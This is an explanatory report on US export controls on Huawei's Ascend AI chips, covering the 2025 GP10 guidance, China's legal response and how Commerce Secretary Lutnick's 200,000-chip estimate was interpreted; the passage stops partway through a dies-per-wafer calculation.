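# Howard Lutnick on Huawei's AI chips and the 2025 Ascend export-control guidance

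## US chip export controls and Huawei before May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the US Department of Commerce warned companies around the world that using Ascend AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei could break US export law. Three weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that China would make roughly 200,000 advanced chips that year. Both statements relate to a policy that began in 2019 as a measure against Huawei, a maker of phones and network equipment, and grew into an attempt to limit how much AI computing power China can buy or build. The policy cost Huawei most of its chip suppliers, but the company has since become the main Chinese designer of AI chips.

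### Lutnick, Kessler and the Bureau of Industry and Security

Lutnick became Commerce Secretary on 21 February 2025, after a Senate vote of 51 to 45, according to the Miller Center's *Howard Lutnick (2025- )*. His official biography, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Howard Lutnick*, lists his earlier posts as chairman and chief executive of the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald and co-chair of Donald Trump's 2024 transition team. He was still in office in December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would answer questions before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

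The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Lutnick's department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These US rules determine which goods, software and technology need a licence before anyone may export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. When BIS restricts a sale, it usually requires a licence rather than forbidding the sale outright, and it announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", the licence requirement works as a ban in practice, as the think tank CSIS explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. But BIS can still approve applications case by case, so an administration can loosen a control without rewriting the rule.

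Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer, has run BIS as under secretary since 13 March 2025. Besides export controls, he is responsible for Section 232 investigations into whether imports threaten national security, and for a rule on foreign information and communications technology in the United States (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Hon. Jeffrey Kessler*). At his confirmation hearing, he told senators that China was catching up in AI and that BIS "must do much more" without burdening American companies with overly complex rules (Kessler, *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler*, 2025). He still held the post in July 2026, when he described the bureau's mission as protecting the country's "critical technology and supply chains" (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

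### Making an AI chip

Engineers design an AI chip's circuit with specialised software, called electronic design automation, and send the design files to a factory. Few chip designers own an advanced factory, so most hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

The foundry turns the files into masks, which work like stencils, and builds the circuit layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon. For each layer, lithography machines project a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines deposit thin films, etch material away and inspect the result. The foundry then has the wafer cut into dies, small rectangles that each carry one copy of the circuit. The share of dies that work is the yield. A packaging plant mounts one or more good dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which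 feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it running, and then tests the finished chip. A shortage of wafers, a low yield or a lack of memory can each limit the number of finished chips.

Foundries rank their manufacturing processes by "node", a label in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process that packs more transistors into the same area.

Advanced chip production relies on US technology at nearly every stage. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reported in 2023 that only American companies had mature software for designing 7 nm chips and that every 7 nm factory in the world relied on controlled US technology. Industry experts told the think tank that all of China's toolmakers together could not supply even 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that such a factory needs. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American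 company Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the Korean firms make their chips on US equipment. This dependence gives BIS its leverage over foreign-owned factories abroad.

### The Entity List, 2019

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019). The list names foreign organisations, and anyone sending them items subject to the EAR needs a licence. The stated reason was that US prosecutors had accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran and obstructing the investigation, and AI chips played no part in the decision.

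The listing cut Huawei off from US-origin goods, including finished chips, but it had much less effect than the department had hoped. The American companies Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling Huawei many advanced chips because they made those chips outside the United States and the rules did not cover them. Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, also used American software to design replacements for American chips and hired foreign foundries to make them on American machines. Industry sources told CSIS that US suppliers were losing revenue chiefly to these replacements.

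### The foreign direct product rules, 2020

BIS responded with a foreign direct product rule, a legal instrument that the later guidance on Ascend chips also depends on. Such a rule extends US control to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts.

In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule to target Huawei. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* describes two kinds of item that the change brought under the EAR: chip designs that Huawei or a listed affiliate produced with controlled US software, and chips that foundries abroad made from Huawei's specifications on controlled US equipment. For example, a Taiwanese foundry that uses American machines to make a chip from a HiSilicon design needs a US licence if it knows that the chip is going to Huawei,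 because the chip is the direct product of those machines. Foundries had 120 days to deliver chips already in production.

That version covered only chips that Huawei designed. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips from factories outside the United States, and it built up a very large stock. In August 2020 BIS closed this route too, by requiring a licence for any foreign-made item based on the specified US technology, whoever had designed it, if a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. The US Department of Commerce announced the change in *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*. BIS listed 38 more affiliates on the same day, many of them parts of Huawei's cloud computing business.

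The 2020 rules seriously damaged Huawei, whose worldwide revenue fell by 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. The company sold 240 million phones in 2019, but early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. It sold most of its consumer phone business, under the Honor brand, and saved its chip stock for network equipment and its most expensive phones.

Two gaps remained. First, BIS could still license individual sales to Huawei. It approved 113 licences worth $61.4 billion over about six months from November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022), though the goods that actually shipped may have been worth less. Second, the August rule applied only to Huawei, so other Chinese designers could keep ordering from TSMC. Huawei later used such firms as intermediaries to obtain Ascend dies from TSMC, according to the Congressional Research Service's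 *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

### From TSMC to SMIC

In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the processors for both. The 2020 rules ended TSMC's production for Huawei. Advanced foundries could not operate without American machines, spare parts and software, and the risk of losing them gave foundries good reason to obey. Huawei turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of processors, which then lagged well behind TSMC.

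BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, with a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Few machines met that test, because nearly every machine that can make a 10 nm chip can also make a 14 nm chip, and factories sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment between the two generations. Applicants correctly pointed this out, and BIS often approved the sale. It granted 188 licences for SMIC, worth $41.9 billion, during the same months it was approving sales to Huawei. Industry sources told CSIS that BIS denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants after August 2021, but SMIC may already have been making its first 7 nm chips by then.

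SMIC's December 2020 listing definitively blocked little besides extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest method of printing circuits. Only ASML of the Netherlands supplies complete EUV machines, and the first Trump administration had already reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government to keep them out of China. SMIC used the older deep ultraviolet machines instead. TSMC had reached mass production at 7 nm without EUV by 2018, so the method was workable, but it is slower, less reliable and harder to scale.

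SMIC was selling 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022. On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a much more complex 7 nm processor that HiSilicon had designed and SMIC had made. The think tank CSIS concluded that SMIC had certainly used US equipment, and that Huawei had most likely designed the chip with pirated American software. The evidence on the software is circumstantial. American suppliers had been unable to renew Huawei's software licences since 2020, and Huawei had announced its own tools for 14 nm, a less demanding node, only in March 2023. CSIS considered it harder to determine whether anyone had broken US law than whether they had used US technology.

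### Controls on China as a whole, 2022 to January 2025

Until 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had mainly restricted exports to named companies. On 7 October 2022, it introduced controls that applied to China as a whole. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes two sets of controls, one on advanced computing and the other on semiconductor manufacturing.

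BIS required a licence to send finished AI processors above a performance threshold to anyone in China. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI models, and a new foreign direct product rule extended it to chips made in foreign factories. Processors above the threshold fall into control category 3A090, so a "3A090 chip" is one powerful enough to need a licence.

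BIS restricted the tools for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese plants without a licence. The restrictions applied to processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, with separate limits for two types of memory. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial. CSIS interpreted the aim as setting Chinese chipmaking back as well as halting its progress, since a factory without spare parts, software updates and maintenance might have to return to older technology. The Chinese memory maker YMTC abandoned a planned product, at least for a time, but SMIC continued to advance. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China remained considerable, though they fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to Congressional Research Service figures that exclude sales through other countries.

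Nvidia found a way around the limit on finished chips within weeks. The 2022 threshold combined a chip's computing performance with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the otherwise powerful chips in China as the A800 and H800.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped data-exchange speed from its export-control test, a change that *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains. The main measure became total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by their bit length. BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by die area. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that density separates newer, more efficient chips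 from older ones. The limit also makes it harder to evade the rule by selling several small, efficient chips in place of one large one.

The 2023 package covered more types of chipmaking tools and required a licence to sell controlled chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It also gave foundries warning signs for recognising restricted designs from Chinese customers. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to HBM. Huawei was then buying its HBM from the three dominant suppliers, mostly Samsung, so the measure restricted the supply of a component needed for the last stage of making an Ascend chip.

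Senators questioned Lutnick about the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued on 15 January 2025. The rule would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen partner countries would have had free access to advanced US chips, most others would have needed licences and faced caps on computing power, and licence applications for China, Russia and a few more would have faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the withdrawal on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It never enforced the rule, but formally removed it only in November 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

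### Ascend and Nvidia in early 2025

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI processors, and the models relevant to this report are the 910B, 910C and 910D. Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, describes Huawei as China's primary designer of high-performance chips and Ascend as its attempt to rival Nvidia (Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*).

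Nvidia could not legally sell its best chips, the H100 and the newer Blackwell generation, in China, so Huawei's Ascend chips could find buyers there without beating them. Nvidia could instead offer the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which was better suited to running finished AI models than to training new ones. Smugglers reportedly brought some of the stronger chips into China, but companies there that wanted a large, legal supply mostly had to choose between the H20 and a domestic chip. The terms on which Washington allowed H20 sales therefore also affected demand for Ascend.

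Huawei's difficulty was producing the chips. It depended on SMIC's 7 nm lines, foreign memory that BIS had just restricted, and whatever it had stockpiled. Gaps in the Entity List also helped it. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service say Huawei built Ascend chips at Chinese factories that BIS knew about but had not listed.

### April to June 2025

- 9 April: the US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 in China, and on 14 April adds that the requirement will stay in place indefinitely. Nvidia expects charges of $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.
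- 12 May: after talks in Geneva, the United States and China announce a 90-day truce in their tariff dispute.
- 13 May: BIS publishes the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which names the three Ascend models. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), counts two further guidance documents in the same package, on training AI models for Chinese companies and on the diversion of chips.
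- 4 June: Lutnick testifies on his department's budget before a Senate subcommittee, at the hearing listed as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025).
- 12 June: Kessler testifies before the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) on the BIS budget and export controls.

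## The May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips and China's response

In guidance issued on 13 May 2025, BIS explained why it believes companies probably broke existing export rules when they made Huawei's Ascend chips, and warned others that dealing in those chips could therefore be a violation too. The guidance did not create a new rule. Its warning relies on General Prohibition 10 (GP10), the part of the EAR that covers items connected with an export violation. Under GP10, a person who had no part in the original violation can commit a new one by buying, using or repairing the item while knowing its history.

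### How BIS reaches the user of a chip

GP10 applies when three conditions hold. The item must be subject to the EAR. Someone must do one of the things the rule lists, such as selling, buying, financing, storing, using, transporting or servicing the item. And that person must know that someone has broken the EAR, or is about to, in connection with the item. Lichtenbaum points out that "knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable.

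The Bureau of Industry and Security begins with the chips themselves. It considers any 3A090 chip from a Chinese designer likely to be subject to the EAR, even if a factory outside China made it, because the designer probably used American software or the factory probably used equipment derived from American technology, which would bring the chip under the foreign direct product rules. BIS therefore sees a high probability that someone needed a licence at one or more of these points:

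- when the designer sent the design files to the factory;
- when the factory delivered the chips to the designer or a seller;
- when certain companies on the Entity List, which face stricter foreign direct product rules, took part in the transaction.

Since the EAR covers transfers within a country, Huawei may need a licence even to send design files to SMIC.

BIS reasons that if nobody obtained the licence, producing the chip probably involved a violation. By publishing this conclusion, BIS also told the whole industry that a violation was highly probable, so a company that buys or runs an Ascend chip after 13 May 2025 can no longer easily claim ignorance.

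All of this is a presumption. BIS did not trace the history of any particular chip, and it named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D only as examples of models the presumption covers. The evidence is stronger for the dies that Huawei reportedly obtained from TSMC, which came by a specific route around the rules. For dies that SMIC made, the case depends more on 7 nm factories' general reliance on American tools. BIS issues the licences, so it should know whether it ever approved the production of an Ascend chip, but it left that possibility open in the guidance.

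A company can rebut the presumption, though Crowell & Moring expect this to be difficult. The buyer would need records that only Huawei and its factories hold. BIS tells buyers to confirm with their supplier, before doing anything with the chip, that authorisations exist both for sending the production technology from the designer to the factory and for sending the chip from the factory to the designer or supplier. According to Crowell & Moring, the ordinary licence exceptions for advanced chips do not help because a restriction under GP10 requires a separate waiver.

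The possible penalties are prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges could be the most serious for a foreign data centre, since it might lose access to American chips and software. As its one exemption, BIS will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis of that individual chip's capabilities, such as destructive testing. A laboratory can therefore take an Ascend chip apart, but a company that runs customers' work on a trial cluster would probably not be exempt.

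### The aircraft list and Lichtenbaum's objection

BIS used to apply GP10 mainly to companies that reported their own violations. A company that discovered it had exported something illegally could not deal with the item again until BIS gave it a waiver. Lichtenbaum traces the change to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 18 March 2022 BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of US controls, and it warned that anyone who serviced them, even inside Russia, risked prison or fines. The list eventually covered hundreds of aircraft, and mechanics, fuel suppliers and insurers around the world could no longer claim ignorance of the apparent violations.

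The Ascend guidance follows the same method as the aircraft list, but the evidence behind it is less direct. Anyone could check whether a plane on the aircraft list had flown to Russia, whereas the guidance lists whole chip models, and outsiders cannot see which software or machines were used to produce a given chip. Hughes Hubbard (2025) called the guidance the first warning of its kind to rely on a presumption of high probability. Freshfields compares it to an "is informed" letter, which BIS normally sends to a single company to say that a product needs a licence. BIS used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's H20 in 2025. The guidance was in effect a letter to the entire industry, including the banks that finance data centres and the firms that maintain them.

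It is less clear how far GP10 extends beyond the chip's owner. BIS officials have told industry groups that most activities connected with a Chinese 3A090 chip raise a GP10 problem. In their view, a company would risk violating GP10 if it exported a component that another firm then built into a server containing an Ascend chip. A software company would run the same risk if it sent an update to a computer running on Ascend and the software supported the use of the chip.

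Lichtenbaum calls the legal basis for this reading unclear. GP10 forbids dealing in the item at issue in the violation, here the chip. A company that sells a power supply for the server arguably neither uses nor services the chip. Lichtenbaum wants BIS to publish its interpretation and reasoning, because companies have so far had to rely on what officials told them in meetings.

His objection is persuasive for suppliers of other parts, but it is little help to someone who buys or runs an Ascend chip, because GP10 explicitly includes "buy" and "use". That person's best defence would be to dispute that the chip is subject to the EAR or that it was made illegally.

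### Malaysia's Ascend announcement

The first public test outside China came within a week, on 19 May 2025, when Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would be the first to run Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units by 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reports that Teo's office retracted the remarks a day later without explanation. The project was much smaller at its launch. According to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia’s MITI says govt not involved in AI project*, Teo had said that its first AI cloud, operated by a company called Skyvast, ran on eight Ascend processors.

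Suppose that those eight processors were 910Bs. Skyvast would have bought, stored and used chips that BIS presumes to be illegal. A Malaysian bank that lent money for the purchase would have financed them, and a contractor who replaced a faulty one would have serviced it. The restrictions would apply to all three even if their only connection with the United States was the American technology that BIS believes went into the chips. Hughes Hubbard interpret the guidance to mean that a data centre that wants to comply must stop using the chips until the supplier confirms that BIS authorised them or someone obtains an authorisation. This would also apply to chips that the data centre bought before 13 May, because using them is a continuing activity.

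It remains uncertain what Skyvast had. Lim's *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (2025) reports Huawei's statement that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. That denial and the minister's account can both be true if the chips came through another seller or from outside Malaysia, but neither Huawei nor Skyvast has publicly explained the difference. On 21 May Malaysia's trade ministry said that the government had neither developed nor endorsed the project. The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025) quotes the ministry's promise to comply with export control laws and "emerging guidance from global regulatory authorities", and its reminder that Malaysia has a sovereign right to set its own policies.

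Malaysia had reasons besides the guidance to retreat. Whatever its lawyers thought of GP10, a quarrel over a few Chinese servers would have put a good deal of American investment at risk. American companies such as Oracle were planning large data centres in Malaysia and wanted to fill them with Nvidia chips. US officials were also pressing Malaysia to stop smugglers from sending such chips on to China. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had publicly cited the project as proof that Chinese AI hardware was arriving in the region, and said the Trump administration was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule "just in time".

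### The two press releases

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the guidance in a press release that went further than the guidance itself. According to The Japan Times, it said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon replaced this text, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the new version on 16 May. The new text described the guidance as "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. The revised release is still dated 13 May.

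The revision changed very little in law. A press release cannot extend or narrow GP10, and BIS left the guidance as it was, including its warning to companies "in the United States and abroad". Removing the phrase "anywhere in the world" therefore did not exempt any country. The new text did correct an overstatement in the original release, which treated every use of an Ascend chip as a violation. The guidance supports only a presumption of a violation, which a user may rebut. The change also had diplomatic value because it came days after the Geneva truce.

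### China's statements of May 2025

On 15 May, while the original press release was still causing alarm, China's Commerce Ministry said that the guidance was "not conducive" to long-term cooperation between China and the United States (Value the Markets, *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend*). AP's *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend* (2025) reported that China was still going ahead with its promise under the truce to lift retaliatory measures against the United States.

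On 19 May the Chinese government accused the United States of undermining the consensus reached in Geneva. Under that agreement the United States had cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 percent, and China had cut its own to 10 percent. BIS had already softened its press release, but the new wording evidently did not satisfy Beijing. Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the complaint the next day and called the guidance an attempt to ban Chinese chips altogether.

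In the statement of 21 May, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson warned that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to do so, might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and would have to bear the legal consequences. The spokesperson also complained that the United States wanted to ban Chinese chips worldwide on a "so-called presumption of violation", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

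The threat relies on Article 12 of the law, which forbids any organisation or individual to implement "discriminatory restrictive measures" that a foreign state takes against Chinese citizens or organisations. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* describes two consequences of a violation. Chinese officials can summon a company for an interview, order it to change its conduct and take further action. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can also sue in a Chinese court to stop the conduct and recover damages.

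### Obeying both governments

A European manufacturer might have a Shanghai subsidiary that rents Ascend servers and other factories that depend on American software. If the subsidiary keeps the servers, BIS could accuse it of using chips that it had reason to believe were illegal. If it cancels the contract and cites the American guidance, the Chinese owner of the servers could sue it for implementing a discriminatory measure. Moving the work to another provider for reasons of cost or performance would be safer, but the subsidiary might have to prove that those were its real reasons.

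Even the checks that BIS recommends could put companies in conflict with Chinese law. Neither the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law nor the rules that China issued for it in March 2025 define what it means to "assist in implementing" a foreign measure. Geopolitechs asks whether the phrase covers a contract clause that requires compliance with the US guidance, or a risk assessment prompted by it. A letter asking Huawei to prove that it had a US licence would raise the same question. The law offers no waiver for companies that face conflicting US and Chinese requirements.

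A company could try to cite the conflict as a defense in an American court, because US law sometimes excuses conduct that a foreign government compelled. Geopolitechs doubts this would work. US courts have become less willing to accept the argument from Chinese companies, and judges tend to defer to the US government once it invokes national security.

But China has seldom used Article 12. Geopolitechs identified only one public case, in which a Chinese company had built an oil storage module for a European client. The client withheld nearly 100 million yuan after the United States sanctioned the builder. The Chinese company sued, and the client eventually obtained a US licence and paid. A company that wanted to keep using Ascend chips would also need permission from Washington.

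### What each side has enforced since

China issued its first formal order of this kind on 2 May 2026, when the Commerce Ministry forbade people and companies in China to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries that had allegedly bought Iranian crude. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order covers foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. Anyone who disobeys may face a warning, a correction order or a fine, and injured Chinese parties can bring lawsuits, including against foreign companies. Companies can ask the ministry for an exemption.

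The ministry had held this power since January 2021 but did not use it for more than five years. Its first order named specific US sanctions and set out who had to ignore them. In the May 2025 statement on Ascend chips, by contrast, a spokesperson said only that the US measures might be discriminatory and that those who followed them might be breaking the law. China appears never to have turned that statement into an order. Debevoise observes that China has used its retaliatory powers sparingly, so a company that avoids Ascend chips without announcing why probably has little to fear from the ministry.

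Lawsuits may be the more immediate danger, because a Chinese company can sue under Article 12 without waiting for an official order. In early 2026 the Chinese energy company Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two US banks for about $40 million after the banks blocked its payments because of US sanctions. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). The United States had not sanctioned Haiyue, so a customer or supplier of a targeted company may also be able to bring a claim. A reseller that lost an Ascend contract could try to sue on the same basis, though there is no public record of anyone doing so.

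By early December 2026, BIS was not known to have penalized anyone for using an Ascend chip, but it had punished companies that supplied Huawei. In July 2025 the US chip company Alpha and Omega Semiconductor agreed to pay $4.25 million over product samples that its Chinese facility had passed on to Huawei. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fines US Chip Firm $4.25M for Illegally Forwarding Product Samples* (2025) reports that, in 11 of the 15 violations, the company had reason to know of a violation, a standard that includes awareness of a high probability. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei about $72 million worth of sensors and software, according to BIS (2026). These cases show that BIS will enforce its rules against foreign companies and will rely on the broad definition of knowledge. But both companies had shipped goods to Huawei, which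 BIS could prove from their own records. In a case against an Ascend user, BIS would have to defend its presumption about how Huawei's chips were made.

BIS also appears not to have updated its list of chips, although it promised to do so "as needed". The presumption covers every Chinese 3A090 chip, listed or not, so updating the list is less important. The legal basis for the presumption also remains in place. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips when it formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

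### Relief for data centres in May 2026

On 31 May 2026, BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which covers exports of controlled chips, such as Nvidia's best models, to Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS confirmed that these exports have needed a licence since November 2023. Some exporters had wondered whether the requirement lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. China's Commerce Ministry again accused the United States of abusing export controls, but lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said that BIS had mostly clarified an existing rule.

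That clarification created a problem under GP10 for data centres that already held chips exported without the necessary licence. BIS responded that, "until further notice", the new guidance does not require "bona fide operators" who otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips. All four activities appear in GP10, and Baker McKenzie interpret the statement as relief from it. They also note that BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and Holland & Knight (2026) add that BIS gave no timeline.

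Ascend users cannot safely rely on this relief, because it covers only the consequences of the May 2026 guidance, and BIS has not withdrawn its 2025 warning against using Chinese chips. The difference in treatment probably reflects policy more than law. In both situations, a data centre holds chips that may have reached it through a violation. But shutting down American chips would disrupt customers of American companies, while discouraging the use of Ascend chips protects those companies' market.

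The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since put pressure on some of the data centres that it spared. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems. It also requires a licence to send advanced US chips to Malaysia, unless the recipient is a US company or has a US parent. A Malaysian operator such as Skyvast would therefore need US permission to import Nvidia's advanced chips, and would still risk a penalty if it used Huawei's instead.

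## Lutnick's figure of 200,000 chips and what Huawei shipped in 2025

Lutnick's estimate of about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025 was for China as a whole. His department soon gave the same number as the maximum Huawei could make of its Ascend line alone. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China that year, roughly four times as many. Most of the gap probably comes from parts Huawei had acquired abroad, especially processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

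### The exchange of 4 June 2025

About 80 minutes into the recording of the hearing, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, asked Lutnick how the United States compared with China in making advanced AI chips. "Currently we're making 200,000 wafers," Lutnick said, against a demand of 10 million, according to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. He said a deal with TSMC would bring the number to "1.2 million chips", then corrected himself to say wafers, about 12 percent of demand.

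Coons then asked how many advanced chips China would make that year. "They say they're making them and they are not," Lutnick answered, saying that the United States had restricted the tools for making the best chips. Coons cited a Financial Times figure of fewer than 400,000. "Yeah, I think probably closer to 200,000," Lutnick said. Coons accepted the number for the sake of argument, compared it with "millions in the United States", and moved on to the AI Diffusion Rule.

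Lutnick did not name Huawei, define an advanced chip or say where his number came from. Less than a minute earlier, he had used the same figure, 200,000, for American wafers. He was also speaking loosely. Shortly afterwards, he recalled the Polish prime minister complaining that the Diffusion Rule had put Poland in "tier three", the tier for China and Russia, but Poland was in the middle tier.

Coons's figure probably came from a Financial Times report of February 2025. According to Tsai and Li's summary in the trade publication DIGITIMES, Huawei planned to make 100,000 Ascend 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in 2025, or 400,000 in all. If so, the senator was using one company's production plan as a figure for the whole country, which would not have been far off, since Huawei accounted for more than 75 percent of China's AI chip production. According to TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, the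 same report put Huawei's 2024 output at 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs. Lutnick's figure for 2025 therefore matches the newspaper's figure for 2024. He may have had a separate estimate from his department in mind, but he did not mention one.

Bloomberg understood Lutnick to mean chips such as those used in AI training or smartphones, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). The figure of 200,000 is plausible only for AI chips, because Huawei ships tens of millions of phones, as the research group Epoch AI notes, and SMIC makes advanced processors for them.

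### Kessler's assessment and the later retellings

On 10 June, between the two hearings, Reuters reported that Chinese state media had quoted Huawei's founder and chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, as saying the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements in AI chips. A later letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cites the report. Ren's remark is consistent with a low production figure but is weak evidence for one. He was talking about Huawei's achievements, not how many chips it would ship, and the company had little to gain from looking strong while Washington was deciding how tightly to restrict it.

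Two days later Kessler testified before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee. Zafar reports in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked him whether Lutnick's number was the government's formal projection, and whether it covered Huawei's AI chips or all of China's. Kessler's answer was about Huawei. He said the department's assessment was that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", and that most or all of those chips would go to companies within China, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

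In eight days, a rough guess about China had become an official upper estimate for Huawei's AI chips. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Kessler still warned lawmakers against "a false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, called 200,000 "a surprisingly small number" and asked how China could be closing the gap. Kessler replied that the government was promoting American chips around the world and using export controls to keep American technology out of Huawei's products. He conceded that allies' controls did not fully match those of the United States, and that adversaries were "very good at finding ways around the rules". Huawei, for example, had bought from TSMC through intermediaries.

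Lawmakers soon merged the two statements. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, correctly credited Kessler with the estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips. In another letter to Lutnick on 25 August, Moolenaar attributed the figure to Lutnick's own Senate testimony. He also described it as the number Huawei could "indigenously manufacture", a condition that neither official is reported to have stated.

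Senator Chris Coons kept closer to what Lutnick had said. At a later hearing, he recalled Lutnick testifying that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, while American and allied companies made more than 10 million, according to his office's *Senator Coons pushes for more investments in U.S. AI leadership*. In June, Lutnick had used the 10 million figure for American demand, and he was talking about wafers, not chips, though Coons may have had another source for it.

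### From wafers to finished chips

It matters a great deal whether 200,000 refers to wafers, dies or chips. Epoch AI puts each of the two processor dies in a 910C at about 665 square millimetres. The 910B has one such die. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 106 dies if none went to waste. But dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some are lost at the edge. A common approximation, for a wafer of radius *r* and a die of area *S*, is

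dies per wafer ≈ π*r*²/*S* − 2π*r*/√(2*S*)

With these numbers, the edge costs about 26 dies and leaves about 80.

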